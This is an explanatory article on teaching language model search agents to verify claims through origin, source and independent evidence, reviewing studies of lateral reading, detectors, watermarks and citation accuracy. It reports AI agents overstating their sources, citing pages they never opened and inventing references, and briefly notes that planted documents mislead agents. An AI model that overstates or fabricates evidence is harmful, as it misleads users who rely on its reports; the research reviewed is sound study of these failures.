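# Training language model agents to verify claims by their context

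## What it means to check a claim by its context

Checking a claim by its context means judging it from evidence outside the claim itself, such as where it first appeared and who stands behind it. For example, in the fourth-grade Virginia history textbook *Our Virginia: Past and Present*, Joy Masoff wrote that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy in the American Civil War, including two black battalions under General Stonewall Jackson. The sentence looks plausible because it names a commander and a number of units and appears in a schoolbook. In October 2010 the Washington Post asked Masoff about her sources. She had done her research on the internet, partly on the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, an organisation that honours Confederate soldiers. The education researchers Wineburg and McGrew (2017) retell the story in *Lateral Reading* and add that no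 evidence supports the claim.

A reader who looks only at Masoff's sentence is doing content inspection: judging a claim from the item itself, meaning its pixels, wording, style or plausibility. Software that searches an image for traces of AI generation does the same kind of work. A context check judges a claim from evidence outside the item: its origin, its source, related events and other reports. (This has nothing to do with a language model's "context window", the stretch of text the model can take in at once.)

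Investigators have four context checks, and the order matters because a bad result early on often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Origin: where did the claim first appear, and does it go back to a primary source, the record or document on which other reports of it depend? Masoff's trail led to a website and not to a wartime record.
2. Source: who makes the claim, and what do others say about them? A society that honours Confederate soldiers has an interest in this one.
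3. Fit with events: does the claim agree with known dates, places and records? Jackson died in May 1863. The only Confederate document on drafting Black soldiers dates from seventeen days before Lee's surrender in April 1865, nearly two years after Jackson's death.
4. Independent agreement: do sources that did not get the claim from each other, or from a common origin, report the same thing? Ten websites that had all copied the Sons of Confederate Veterans would count as one.

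### Where the habits come from

Part of this practice comes from open-source intelligence, where "open source" means public material, not software. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) defines it as intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information to serve a specific need. The work consists of collection, processing, analysis, verification against other sources, and reporting. The paper reviews 74 studies of AI in this field and finds much more work on collection and analysis than on verification. More than twenty of the studies raised concerns about hallucination, in which a model presents invented material as fact. Only one measured how often it happened in a working open-source intelligence system, and it found a rate of 4% under favourable conditions.

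The better evidence about people comes from education research. In 1991 Wineburg described how historians judge a document by asking who wrote it, placing it in its time and comparing it with other documents. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, trace most later teaching about sources to that work. About 25 years after it, Wineburg and McGrew asked whether expert readers did as well on the web.

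The researchers recruited 45 people: ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and faculty posts, and 25 Stanford undergraduates. Each person worked on live websites and thought aloud while the researchers recorded the screen. At the start of every task, the researchers reminded participants that they could go anywhere on the web.

One task put two articles about school bullying side by side. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the other from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's page has a logo, an abstract, references and a doctor's name. Every fact-checker rated the Academy more reliable, but 60% of the students chose the College. Historians often wavered, and seven of the ten mentioned the College's reference list as a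 sign of legitimacy.

Unlike the other readers, the fact-checkers left the page. One spent eight seconds on the College's page, searched for the organisation's name, read about its founding on Wikipedia, and came back after a minute and twenty seconds. He understood the meaning of the article's advice that schools should single out no group for protection only after this. In lateral reading, as Wineburg and McGrew call it, a reader leaves a page to find out what others say about it and its author. In vertical reading, the reader stays on the page and weighs its features.

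A second task concerned minimumwage.com, a site with an article warning that Danish-style wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. Its "About" page names the Employment Policies Institute, which describes its research as nonpartisan. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both, and neither site discloses this. All ten fact-checkers found the connection. Six historians and 40% of the students also found it, many of them only after a prompt to find out who was behind the site.

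In the third task, participants had to find out who had paid the legal bill of more than a million dollars in *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit by nine school students against the state's teacher tenure rules. (The answer is David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.)

| Measure | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Judging the Academy's site (0–2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
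| Who is behind minimumwage.com, before any prompt (0–4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.52 |
| Who paid in *Vergara* (0–4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Average time to name the payer | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The last row shows that lateral reading is not always faster. The fact-checkers were slowest here because they read through the search results before clicking and then confirmed the name elsewhere. The row also shows that a primary source helps only if it addresses the question. One historian followed his training and went to the court brief, where he spent nearly three minutes, but the brief never mentions Welch.

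These large differences come from a small study. Wineburg and McGrew concede that small samples exaggerate differences, that they chose the sites themselves, and that people don't normally browse against a clock with a researcher watching. Spector (2017), in *Fact checkers outperform historians when evaluating online information*, quotes Wineburg calling the study "the opposite of a random sample". The scoring also partly rewards lateral reading itself, because full marks on minimumwage.com required naming Berman, which nobody could do from the site alone. The fact-checkers also already knew which way different outlets lean and how companies push their pages up the search rankings, and the study doesn't show how well lateral reading works without that knowledge.

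### Teaching the method to people

Mike Caulfield, who teaches information literacy, reduced the practice to a routine called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. In *SIFT for AI*, he recalls testing each technique on hundreds of examples and cutting every step he could. For instance, students now type the address of the site they are checking and the word "wikipedia" into Google, instead of going to Wikipedia and searching there.

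Caulfield and Wineburg explain SIFT for general readers in their 2023 book *Verified*. Oregon State Ecampus summarises the book's advice as gathering context before analysing anything: the source's reputation, what others have said about the claim, and the reader's own expertise and stake in it. SIFT covers a claim's origin, its source and, loosely, whether other sources agree, but it has no separate step for checking the claim against dates and places, which open-source investigators do routinely.

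In *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) tested whether the teaching works by comparing 136 first-year students who took an earlier version of Caulfield's course with 94 who had ordinary civics lessons. After the lessons, each student judged four online items. To earn full marks on an item, a student had to search beyond the page and reach the correct verdict. Students from the course earned full marks on an average of 1.07 items, and the others on 0.03. The relative gain is large, but it starts from almost nothing, and 39% of the students who took the course did not earn full marks on any item.

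Before the course, students said that they checked other sources and looked into authors somewhere between "sometimes" and "often", but only 7% of them did so and reached the right verdict on at least one item. They knew that sources have biases, and they got 74% of the questions on a media literacy test right.

Fendt and colleagues pooled 64 controlled studies with 17,120 participants. They report effects as *g*, the gap between taught and untaught groups in standard deviations. The average across all teaching methods was 0.42. Lateral reading had the largest effect, 0.55, but results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one. Across all methods, teaching improved search behaviour (0.51) more than judgements of credibility (0.29).

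The gains may also fade. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a July 2026 trial with a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults, found small improvements right after the lesson, some of them indistinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, including the one that had no lesson, and the differences between them were no longer detectable.

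### How a search agent works

Language models make content inspection even less useful, because they easily produce the cues that misled the historians. In *Traditional Information Literacy Instruction Prepares Students to Evaluate AI Texts*, Laflen (2026) asked Google's Gemini chatbot for a paper with real sources arguing that buildings should do without stairs. She got a tidy essay with three references to well-known organisations. Two did not exist as cited. The third, a World Health Organization report on disability, is real but does not argue for abolishing stairs. Letting a model search before it answers should reduce invented references, but does not by itself prevent it from misusing real ones.

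A language model by itself only continues a text. A search agent is a model that chooses its own searches, reads the results and decides when to answer. To build one, developers connect a language model to software that detects requests in its output. When the model writes a request to search or open a page, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Palmieri and colleagues describe the usual pattern, ReAct (for "reason and act"), as a loop in which the model writes some reasoning, uses a tool, observes the result and repeats.

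Four things happen in such a run, and people in the 2017 study went wrong at most of them.

- The model writes a query. One historian did leave minimumwage.com to investigate it, but she searched for little more than its name. She got a page of results from the very organisation she was looking into, and gave up.
- A search engine returns a ranked list, usually of titles, addresses and short extracts. The rank reflects the engine's estimate of relevance, which site owners work hard to influence. It is no guarantee of truth.
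- The model opens some of the pages, and their text joins the running record alongside its own reasoning. A false page enters the same way as a true one, which is why experimenters can mislead agents by planting documents.
- The model stops, either by writing an answer or by hitting a limit that the developers set. One student in the *Vergara* task took Welch's name from a teachers' union site after 34 seconds and stopped there. A fact-checker took 16 seconds longer to find the name, and then confirmed it in the Washington Post.

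A search agent can open many other pages without reading laterally. It could read twenty pages about Danish wages and cite them all in its answer, but never check the source by searching for who runs minimumwage.com.

### What prompting and training change

The easiest way to change how an agent checks claims is to change its prompt, which doesn't require changing the model itself. In March 2025, Caulfield wrote a prompt called Deep Background that runs to thousands of words. It instructs a model to look for conflicting sources, sort the evidence and assess each source in a structured report. Much shorter prompts can also make a difference. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, passes on Caulfield's example of a photograph with a false caption. Google's AI Mode usually recognized the caption as false but occasionally accepted it. A follow-up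 question asking for the evidence for and against the caption led it to call the photograph a fake, though this is a single anecdote about one picture. Even with a detailed prompt, a model can fill in a heading like "source assessment" when its searches found nothing to put there.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Developers collect trajectories, the full records of runs with their reasoning, searches, pages read and final answers. These may come from skilled people or from a stronger model. The developers discard the bad ones and train the model to make each recorded step more probable, given everything that came before it. In symbols, training minimises

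−Σ log *p*(step *t* | everything before step *t*)

over the steps the model has to produce. Developers normally leave the text of retrieved pages out of the sum, since the model does not have to write it. The formula measures resemblance. A model can get very good at writing queries that look like an investigator's without learning when a query has failed.

Reinforcement learning needs no example to copy. The model attempts a question many times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the steps of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less probable. Suppose the model attempts a question with a known answer eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.375. A simple version of the method subtracts this average from each reward, so the steps of each right attempt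 are reinforced with a weight of 0.625 and those of each wrong attempt are discouraged with a weight of 0.375. The model can learn ways of searching that nobody showed it. But a lucky guess that turns out right gets the same 0.625 as an attempt that traced the claim to its origin.

All three methods can produce something that looks like checking, but it is an open question whether agents can acquire the habits themselves or only imitate them. The students in the civics course show that people, too, can imitate the habits without acquiring them. One way to test an agent is to remove every page about Berman and Company from its search results. An agent that really checks sources should then become less sure about who is behind minimumwage.com, while one that only imitates checking would write the same confident paragraph as before.

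## What inspecting the content can and cannot settle

An agent that receives a picture with a caption could skip the search and run the picture through an AI-image detector. That would address only one of three questions that people often confuse:

- Did AI make or alter the picture?
- Did what the picture shows really happen?
- Does the caption give the picture's true setting, meaning the right people, place and date?

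After US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, both real and synthetic pictures spread, and some of each kind were true and others false.

| Picture | AI-made? | Did it happen? | True setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo that President Trump posted of Maduro aboard the USS Iwo Jima | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| Photo of a US soldier with a hooded captive, captioned as Maduro | No | Yes, in Iraq in 2003 | No |
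| Picture of Maduro led from a plane by men in fatigues | Yes | Broadly: he did arrive in US custody | No, since no camera recorded this scene |
| Selfie of a woman with Maduro handcuffed in the back of a car | Yes | No | No |

A perfect AI detector would not catch misinformation that uses real photos and videos, such as two examples in AFP's *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture* (2026). The captive in the 2003 photo is Saddam Hussein, and the video of Venezuelans supposedly celebrating in their underwear, which Trump shared, shows a student run at the University of California, Los Angeles.

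The plane picture is harder to classify. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, compared it with genuine footage, in which people in black jackets surround Maduro. It also found an X user who said they had made the picture with AI. CBS News found that a video made from the picture was posted about 12 hours before Maduro's real arrival. The picture is fake, but anyone who concluded from this that Maduro was not in US custody would have been wrong. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, reports that the selfie carries the same kind of AI marking, and the event it shows never happened.

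*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) calls the two jobs authentication and verification. Its example is a photo of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. Authentication establishes that the photo is genuine, but to verify whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile, New York Times reporters had to ask weapons experts.

### Detectors against evidence

*Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) used two existing datasets to test whether AI-image detectors help check claims made by a picture and a caption together.

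*MMFakeBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 11,000 picture-caption pairs. The text is false in 30% of them, the picture contradicts the facts in 10%, the picture and text don't belong together in 30%, and the remaining 30% are real. The other dataset, DGM4, comes from *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation* (Shao, Wu and Liu, 2023). It contains 230,000 picture-caption pairs from news, about two-thirds of them altered by swapping a face, changing an expression, replacing the caption with another about the same person, or reversing the caption's emotional words.

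Sagar and colleagues ran five detectors that use only the picture and check for signs such as unnatural texture or sensor noise. They also built a two-stage evidence-based system.

1. A language model that can read images investigates the caption and the picture separately. At each step it picks a tool, such as web search or date detection, and stores the result. The system explores several sequences of steps and extends the promising ones, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each sequence gets a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the search (*S*<sub>T</sub>) and another for the strength of the evidence (*S*<sub>C</sub>). The search can stop early only when *S*<sub>T</sub> × *S*<sub>C</sub> passes a threshold, so a confident answer from a thin search is not enough.
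2. Two copies of a model argue over the evidence, one as sceptic and one as supporter, with a penalty for citing only old evidence. A third model reads the argument and gives the verdict.

The search score rewards varied tools and coherent steps. It does not measure whether the sources are independent, so several copies of one report could look like strong evidence.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged items that really are fake) with recall *R* (the share of fakes that get flagged):

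F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 score can be calculated for the real items as well as for the fakes, and the published figures are consistent with an average of the two. Suppose 80 of 100 items are real and a detector labels every item real. Its accuracy is 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for real items and 0 for fakes, an average of 0.44.

| System | MMFakeBench accuracy | MMFakeBench F1 | DGM4 accuracy | DGM4 F1 |
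|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAMNet | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| BNext-M | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| NPR | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| FatFormer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| ProDet | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Evidence-based system with a detector | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Evidence-based system alone | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The large gap between the detectors and the evidence-based system probably doesn't reflect a fair comparison. Sagar and colleagues most likely graded the detectors on whether the picture was fake, and the evidence-based system on whether the claim was false. FatFormer's average recall on MMFakeBench was 0.53. If 70% of the claims were false, a system with that recall could reach an accuracy of at most about 0.72, but FatFormer's was 0.79. On DGM4, about 46% of the pictures are unaltered, so a detector that called every picture real would get an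 accuracy of 0.46 and an F1 of 0.32, close to the scores of four of the five detectors. The detectors still did badly at telling fake pictures from real ones.

Training matters here too. Shao and colleagues trained two other detectors on DGM4, and these told altered pictures from unaltered ones with 82–83% accuracy. Sagar and colleagues describe no such training. The evidence-based system's score of 0.55 on DGM4 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.49 that coin flips would get.

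Sagar and colleagues found that the evidence-based system did worse when they gave it a detector's verdict and confidence as additional evidence, available to the search and to both sides of the debate. F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.74 on MMFakeBench and from 0.55 to 0.51 on DGM4, with more false alarms and more misses. In one failure, someone had used software that leaves few traces to replace a person's face in the picture. The detector returned "real" with high confidence, the system cut short its examination of the picture, and both debaters cited the detector. The evidence supported the caption, so the final verdict was "real".

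### What each content check proves

An invisible watermark is a pattern that an image generator hides in the pixels for matching software to detect. Google's is called SynthID, and Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that OpenAI began adding it to its own images in May 2026. A positive result is strong evidence that a participating company's tool made or changed at least part of the file, but it doesn't show whether the picture is wholly invented or an edited photograph.

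*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes how this can be used to deceive. Someone uses an AI tool to erase a trivial detail from a genuine photo. The new file correctly carries an AI mark, and people who want to dismiss the photo can now point to that mark.

A negative result means much less. In a July 2026 analysis carried by GDN Online, Reuters generated 40 images with Meta's Muse Image. Meta's checker recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. Full Fact found SynthID in some copies of the plane picture but not in others. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* reports that one widely shared version looked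 like a photograph of a television screen, and that the watermark was detectable in a clearer copy. Many images never had a watermark, because openly available models don't have to add one.

The checking software can also fail. Indicator reported in July that when fact-checkers at Lead Stories uploaded a different file in the same chat, Google's checker seemed to repeat its verdict on the first one. Google says it has fixed the bug, but an agent that checks many files in one session should still test for this kind of error.

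The C2PA (Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity) standard attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. The signature also covers a hash, a number computed from the file that changes if the file does. A valid record proves that the file has not changed since a particular signer signed it. Whether the record itself is true depends on the signer. A forger could photograph an AI image on a screen and sign the result as a camera original with a stolen certificate. Records signed on an ordinary offline computer are also weak, because the owner controls the software that writes them.

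Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from signed records, watermarks and fingerprints (hashes that also match slightly altered copies), assuming that a secure online service had made and signed the file. Only 20 combinations gave high confidence. In each of these, either a valid record was attached to the file or a watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file.

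Most files have no provenance record. Schellmann and colleagues followed one news organisation that adopted C2PA and kept the records intact internally, but its publishing system removed them before readers saw the photos. Social media platforms also regularly remove such data.

**Forensic traces.** Detectors of the kind in *Fact or Fake?* need no cooperation from whoever made the picture. Young and colleagues guess that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which off-the-shelf detectors had a precision below 70% on difficult images. Even if a detector is 95% accurate on both real and synthetic pictures, half of the pictures it flags will be real when one picture in 20 is synthetic.

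Ordinary use makes detection harder. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) warns that tests on clean files may not reflect performance on compressed files and screenshots. Tools for deliberate evasion are also easy to find. In *WildFakeToolBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 156 image-processing tools from public sources, and the most effective tool against each of six detectors evaded it in 25% to 100% of attempts, depending on the detector. Detectors also disagree, as two did when CBS News ran them on another picture of Maduro, with soldiers in an aircraft, which CBS never confirmed.

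A column in the Butler Eagle describes a picture of Maduro inside a military plane with a double row of passenger windows. That flaw is good evidence of a fake, but a better image generator would not have made it. The column also notes that Maduro left Caracas by helicopter, which would count against the picture even if the windows looked right.

Text can also be checked for contradictions. If a report puts the same person in two cities at the same hour, at least one of the statements is false. The contradiction does not show which, and it may come from a typing error or a bad translation. Consistency proves even less, since Masoff's false sentence about Jackson's black battalions contains no contradiction.

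### When the content is all there is

Sometimes there is little outside evidence. A private recording may exist in only one copy, with no earlier appearance online. In the first minutes of a news event, there may be no other pictures for comparison. The fake video of Maduro leaving the plane was online for half a day before anyone could film the real arrival. During that time, a watermark was among the best evidence available, and it correctly indicated that the video was fake.

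Inspecting content is most useful when it finds signs of fabrication, since the investigator learns little from a clean result. The New York Times faced this problem with the photo that Trump posted. *As AI images flood the internet*, by Trusting News, quotes the newspaper's explanation that "currently there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images". The Times published the photo anyway, with context about what it did and didn't know. An agent can likewise narrow its answer to what it can support, for example that the president posted this picture at a certain time.

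### What a result should change

How much a content check settles depends on the claim. A SynthID mark is enough to reject the claim that an image is an untouched photograph. But if the image is offered as evidence that Maduro is in US custody, the agent has to discard it and look for other evidence.

In the table below, "negative" means that the check ran but didn't find what it was meant to find. For a signed record, it means the signature or hash doesn't match. "Missing" means there was nothing to check or no tool to check it with.

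| Check | Positive | Negative | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Stop treating the file as an untouched photo. Look for an original and find out what AI changed. | Try a larger, cleaner copy. Don't count the result as evidence that the picture is real. | No change |
| Signed record | Trust that the file is unchanged since signing. Investigate the signer and use the dates and edits as leads. | Don't rely on the record. Look for the signed version and compare. | No change, unless this source normally signs its files |
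| AI-image detector | Give the picture's origin more searches. Don't reject the claim on this alone. | Continue as if the check had not run. | No change |
| Contradictions in a text | Find out which statement is wrong and whether the original has the same error. | No change | Get the full text if only an extract is available. |

When outside evidence is available, the simplest safeguard is to run the detector after the searches and never stop checking just because it returns "real". In the face-swap failure, the system had the detector's answer from the start and stopped examining the one part of the claim that was false.

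## Tracing a claim to its first appearance and judging the source

Most claims reach an agent second-hand. A newspaper might cite a magazine that cites a report, and each writer may shorten, round or misread what came before. To trace a claim, an agent follows the citations back to the primary source and compares the claim with it.

1. Write the claim down exactly: the number, what it counts, which group it describes and over what period. These are the parts most likely to change.
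2. Follow the citation. Open the cited page, find the passage, and repeat from there. A phrase like "studies show" is no citation.
3. When the citations run out, search for distinctive details. An odd number or an unusual phrase in quotation marks works better than the topic, because people who copy a claim tend to keep these.
4. Restrict the search to dates before the oldest copy found so far, and repeat until nothing older turns up.
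5. Look for archived copies of pages that have changed or disappeared. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated snapshots of many pages.
6. Stop at a document that rests on observation or records, such as a survey report with its questions and counts, a court filing or a witness's own photograph.

### An invented example

Everything in this example is invented. An agent has to check a newspaper's statement that 40% of nurses are leaving the profession this year. The trail has three pages:

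| Page | Date shown | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 20 May | 40% of nurses are leaving the profession this year |
| Trade magazine | 6 May | Four in ten nurses plan to quit, according to a union survey of 412 |
| Union's survey report | 11 June | 165 of the 412 night-shift nurses who replied, at three hospitals, had "considered leaving" their current job |

The newspaper links to the magazine, but the magazine's link to the survey is dead. The agent searches for "412", "nurses" and "survey" and finds the union's report. The report is dated June, which can't be right because the magazine described it five weeks earlier. An archived copy shows the same file online on 2 May, and the June date comes from the union's move to a new website. The report prints the question and the counts, so the agent can stop there.

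The 40% figure was repeated correctly. Of the 412 nurses who responded, 165 had thought about leaving their jobs. But as the claim was repeated, thinking about leaving a job became planning to quit and then leaving the profession, and night-shift nurses at three hospitals became nurses in general. The union had sent out 1,100 questionnaires, so if none of the nurses who didn't respond had thought about leaving, the share would be 15%.

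The agent should say that the survey does not support the newspaper's statement and explain what the survey did find. It should not call the statement false, because nobody in this chain counted nurses who left the profession.

An agent that only looked for "40%" in the report would have accepted the newspaper's claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of check fails. They hand-labelled 256 numerical claims in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A check that only tested whether the value appeared somewhere accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers.

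Their own checker also compares the words around a number with the candidate source. Human labellers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. On the web, a failed trace is likewise weak evidence that a claim is false.

### Where tracing goes wrong

The earliest page an agent finds may not be where the claim first appeared. Claims spread through speech, print, private messages and since-deleted posts, and search engines miss many pages. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) adds that search rankings may favour recent documents, which can distort the apparent order of events. An agent should therefore report "the earliest copy found" unless it has evidence that nothing came before it.

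Page dates can also mislead the agent. If the agent in the example had searched only for pages from before 6 May, it could have missed the union's report because the report's date was wrong, so it helps to run each search with and without the date limit. Wikipedia shows when an article was last edited, but the agent has to check the edit history to find out when a particular sentence was added. An archive snapshot proves that a page existed by a certain day, but the page may be older than its first snapshot.

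The first appearance of a claim can also be false. The union could have made up its replies, or mostly unhappy nurses might have answered. Tracing tells the agent whose evidence to examine, but the agent still has to examine it. What counts as good evidence also depends on the question. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) recommends primary sources for questions about what a political party's policies are, but considers secondary sources appropriate when people doubt the primary source.

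Sometimes the agent finds the right document but can't open it. In *DUET* (2026), an agent's sourcing rules require it to look for another form of the same disclosure, such as a web version of a financial filing. If it has to use a secondary source, it must name that source and treat the figure as less certain. It may write "confirmed" only about figures it has read in the primary text.

### How well systems follow a citation

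Researchers have measured the second step of the procedure far more than the others, mostly by asking whether a page that an agent cites supports the sentence it is attached to. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. Software then paired every sentence with the pages it cited, fetched those pages and scored each pair on three yes-or-no measures:

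- Link Works: does the address return a readable page?
- Relevant Content: is the page about the same topic as the sentence?
- Fact Check: does the page support the facts in the sentence? If it contradicts them, leaves them out or leaves the matter uncertain, the pair fails.

A language model judged the relevance of each page and its Fact Check result, which shows whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. Fact Check doesn't measure whether the sentence is true, so a true sentence fails if its link is wrong, and a false one passes if it accurately repeats a false page. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but Fact Check scores ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The lowest of the three open models scored 24% on Fact Check.

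Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches and other requests to outside software, for two of the models.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 Fact Check | Claude Opus 4.6 Fact Check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the figures for links and relevance stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model attaches facts to the wrong page more easily as it reads more pages.

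That is plausible, but the scoring may account for part of the fall. The software scores each cited page separately, so a sentence that takes half its facts from one page and half from another could fail on both. An agent with more pages to draw on will probably write more such sentences. The software also applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if the citation belongs only to the last sentence.

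Other tests give quite different numbers, so a citation score means little unless readers know how it was scored. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system reached 65% for citation quality.

Newer models still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) studies "smoothing", in which an agent draws a conclusion that is stronger or broader than its sources allow, much as the newspaper did with the nurses. Two agents collected evidence for and against each report's main conclusions from the cited documents, and a language model then graded each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A grade of 3 or more meant material smoothing, which the model found in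 85–93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions, depending on the question set, and 25–27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These grades are rough, since a human annotator agreed 62% of the time when the grading model found material smoothing.

One likely cause is that the agents hardly read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search extracts with a median length of 585 characters, which leaves little room for details such as a survey's question wording or response rate.

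Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and instructed them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% of conclusions for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone reduced smoothing much less. With the documents but no instructions, for example, Sonnet 5's rate fell only to 51%.

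Facts can also get lost inside a system that divides the work among several agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared what each agent wrote with what it had received in three open-source systems of this kind. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as mistakes. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all of a search's results together made them in 62%. When the researchers passed on raw extracts instead of written notes and told the lead agent not to use uncited information, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about five percentage points. A tracing agent should likewise keep the original passage next to its link until it writes the answer.

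### Can agents find the origin?

Text-provenance research traces each sentence of a text to its source. In *TROVE* (2025), Zhu, Xiao and colleagues give a model a text and the documents behind it. For every sentence, the model must identify the source sentences and label the relation as quotation, compression (a paraphrase or summary), inference, or other, which includes contradiction. GPT-4o generated the initial answers for the dataset, and eight graduate students spent about 510 hours correcting them, partly because GPT-4o had missed source sentences. The students agreed more on which sentences were the sources than on how to label the relation.

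TROVE tests the last step of tracing a claim, which is comparing it with a possible source. For example, a model has to judge whether "plan to quit" comes from "considered leaving" and how the wording changed. The eleven models tested did well only with a retrieval step that first picked out likely source sentences, and larger models were better at labelling how sentences were related. TROVE supplies the documents, so it doesn't test whether a model can find them.

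*SurveyGen-I* (2025) describes a system that looks for original sources in academic literature. It detects citation markers in a passage, uses a language model to decide which ones point to an original contribution, looks up those papers and adds their abstracts to the writing model's input. This works because academic papers have to cite their sources in a regular form, which newspapers and social media posts don't. An abstract may also leave out the same condition that a later writer dropped.

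No benchmark appears to test whether an agent can find the first appearance of a claim on the open web. *Needle in the Web* (2025) comes fairly close. It requires an agent to find a single page that mentions several given facts, but the page doesn't have to be the oldest, so a later copy could do as well as the original. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues benchmarks that examine how evidence moves through an agent's own run, and none of them covers the whole path. Even a benchmark that did would leave out what happened to the claim before the agent found it.

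Such a test would be hard to build because the right answers are scarce. *VeriTaS* (2026), a fact-checking dataset, required the original post or page for each claim. ClaimReview, the structured data that fact-checkers publish with their articles, gave its address in only 13.3% of cases. *VeriTaS* used a language model to search the articles for the missing addresses and accepted archived copies, but still discarded 105,000 reviews, 52.8% of the total, for lack of a usable original. Even the originals it kept are only the ones that fact-checkers happened to find.

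### What to ask about a publisher

Once the agent knows where a claim comes from, it has to judge who is behind it. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, counts any fact as relevant if it could change how much someone trusts the source. An agent can start with these questions:

- Who owns the publisher, who runs it and who pays for it?
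- Who is its audience, and what does it exist to do?
- Has it taken a public position on the subject, such as endorsing a campaign?
- What do other media say about it, and do they rely on it?
- Has it failed fact-checks, and were they on this topic?

Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 background checks on news outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run site, and tested whether language models could write similar ones. Some models wrote from memory, while others got the results of seven standard searches about the publisher, excluding the volunteers' site and any page linking to it. The score was the share of facts in the volunteers' report that the model's version reproduced.

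Search raised GPT-3.5's score from 22.7% to 26.1% and that of the small model Llama 3 8B from 24.4% to 25.1%. The scoring is noisy, since even the volunteers' reports scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. Both models are also long outdated. The most common omissions were names, such as that of the publication's editor. Schlichtkrull also had 11 researchers evaluate the checks, and reports that the checks helped people as well as models that answer from retrieved documents.

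The claims in a background check also need sources. The volunteers' report on Natural News, a site known for conspiracy theories, says that advertising funds the site, while the model's version lists sales of supplements and other products as the main source of money. Both may be partly right, but an agent should cite a source for whichever claim it repeats.

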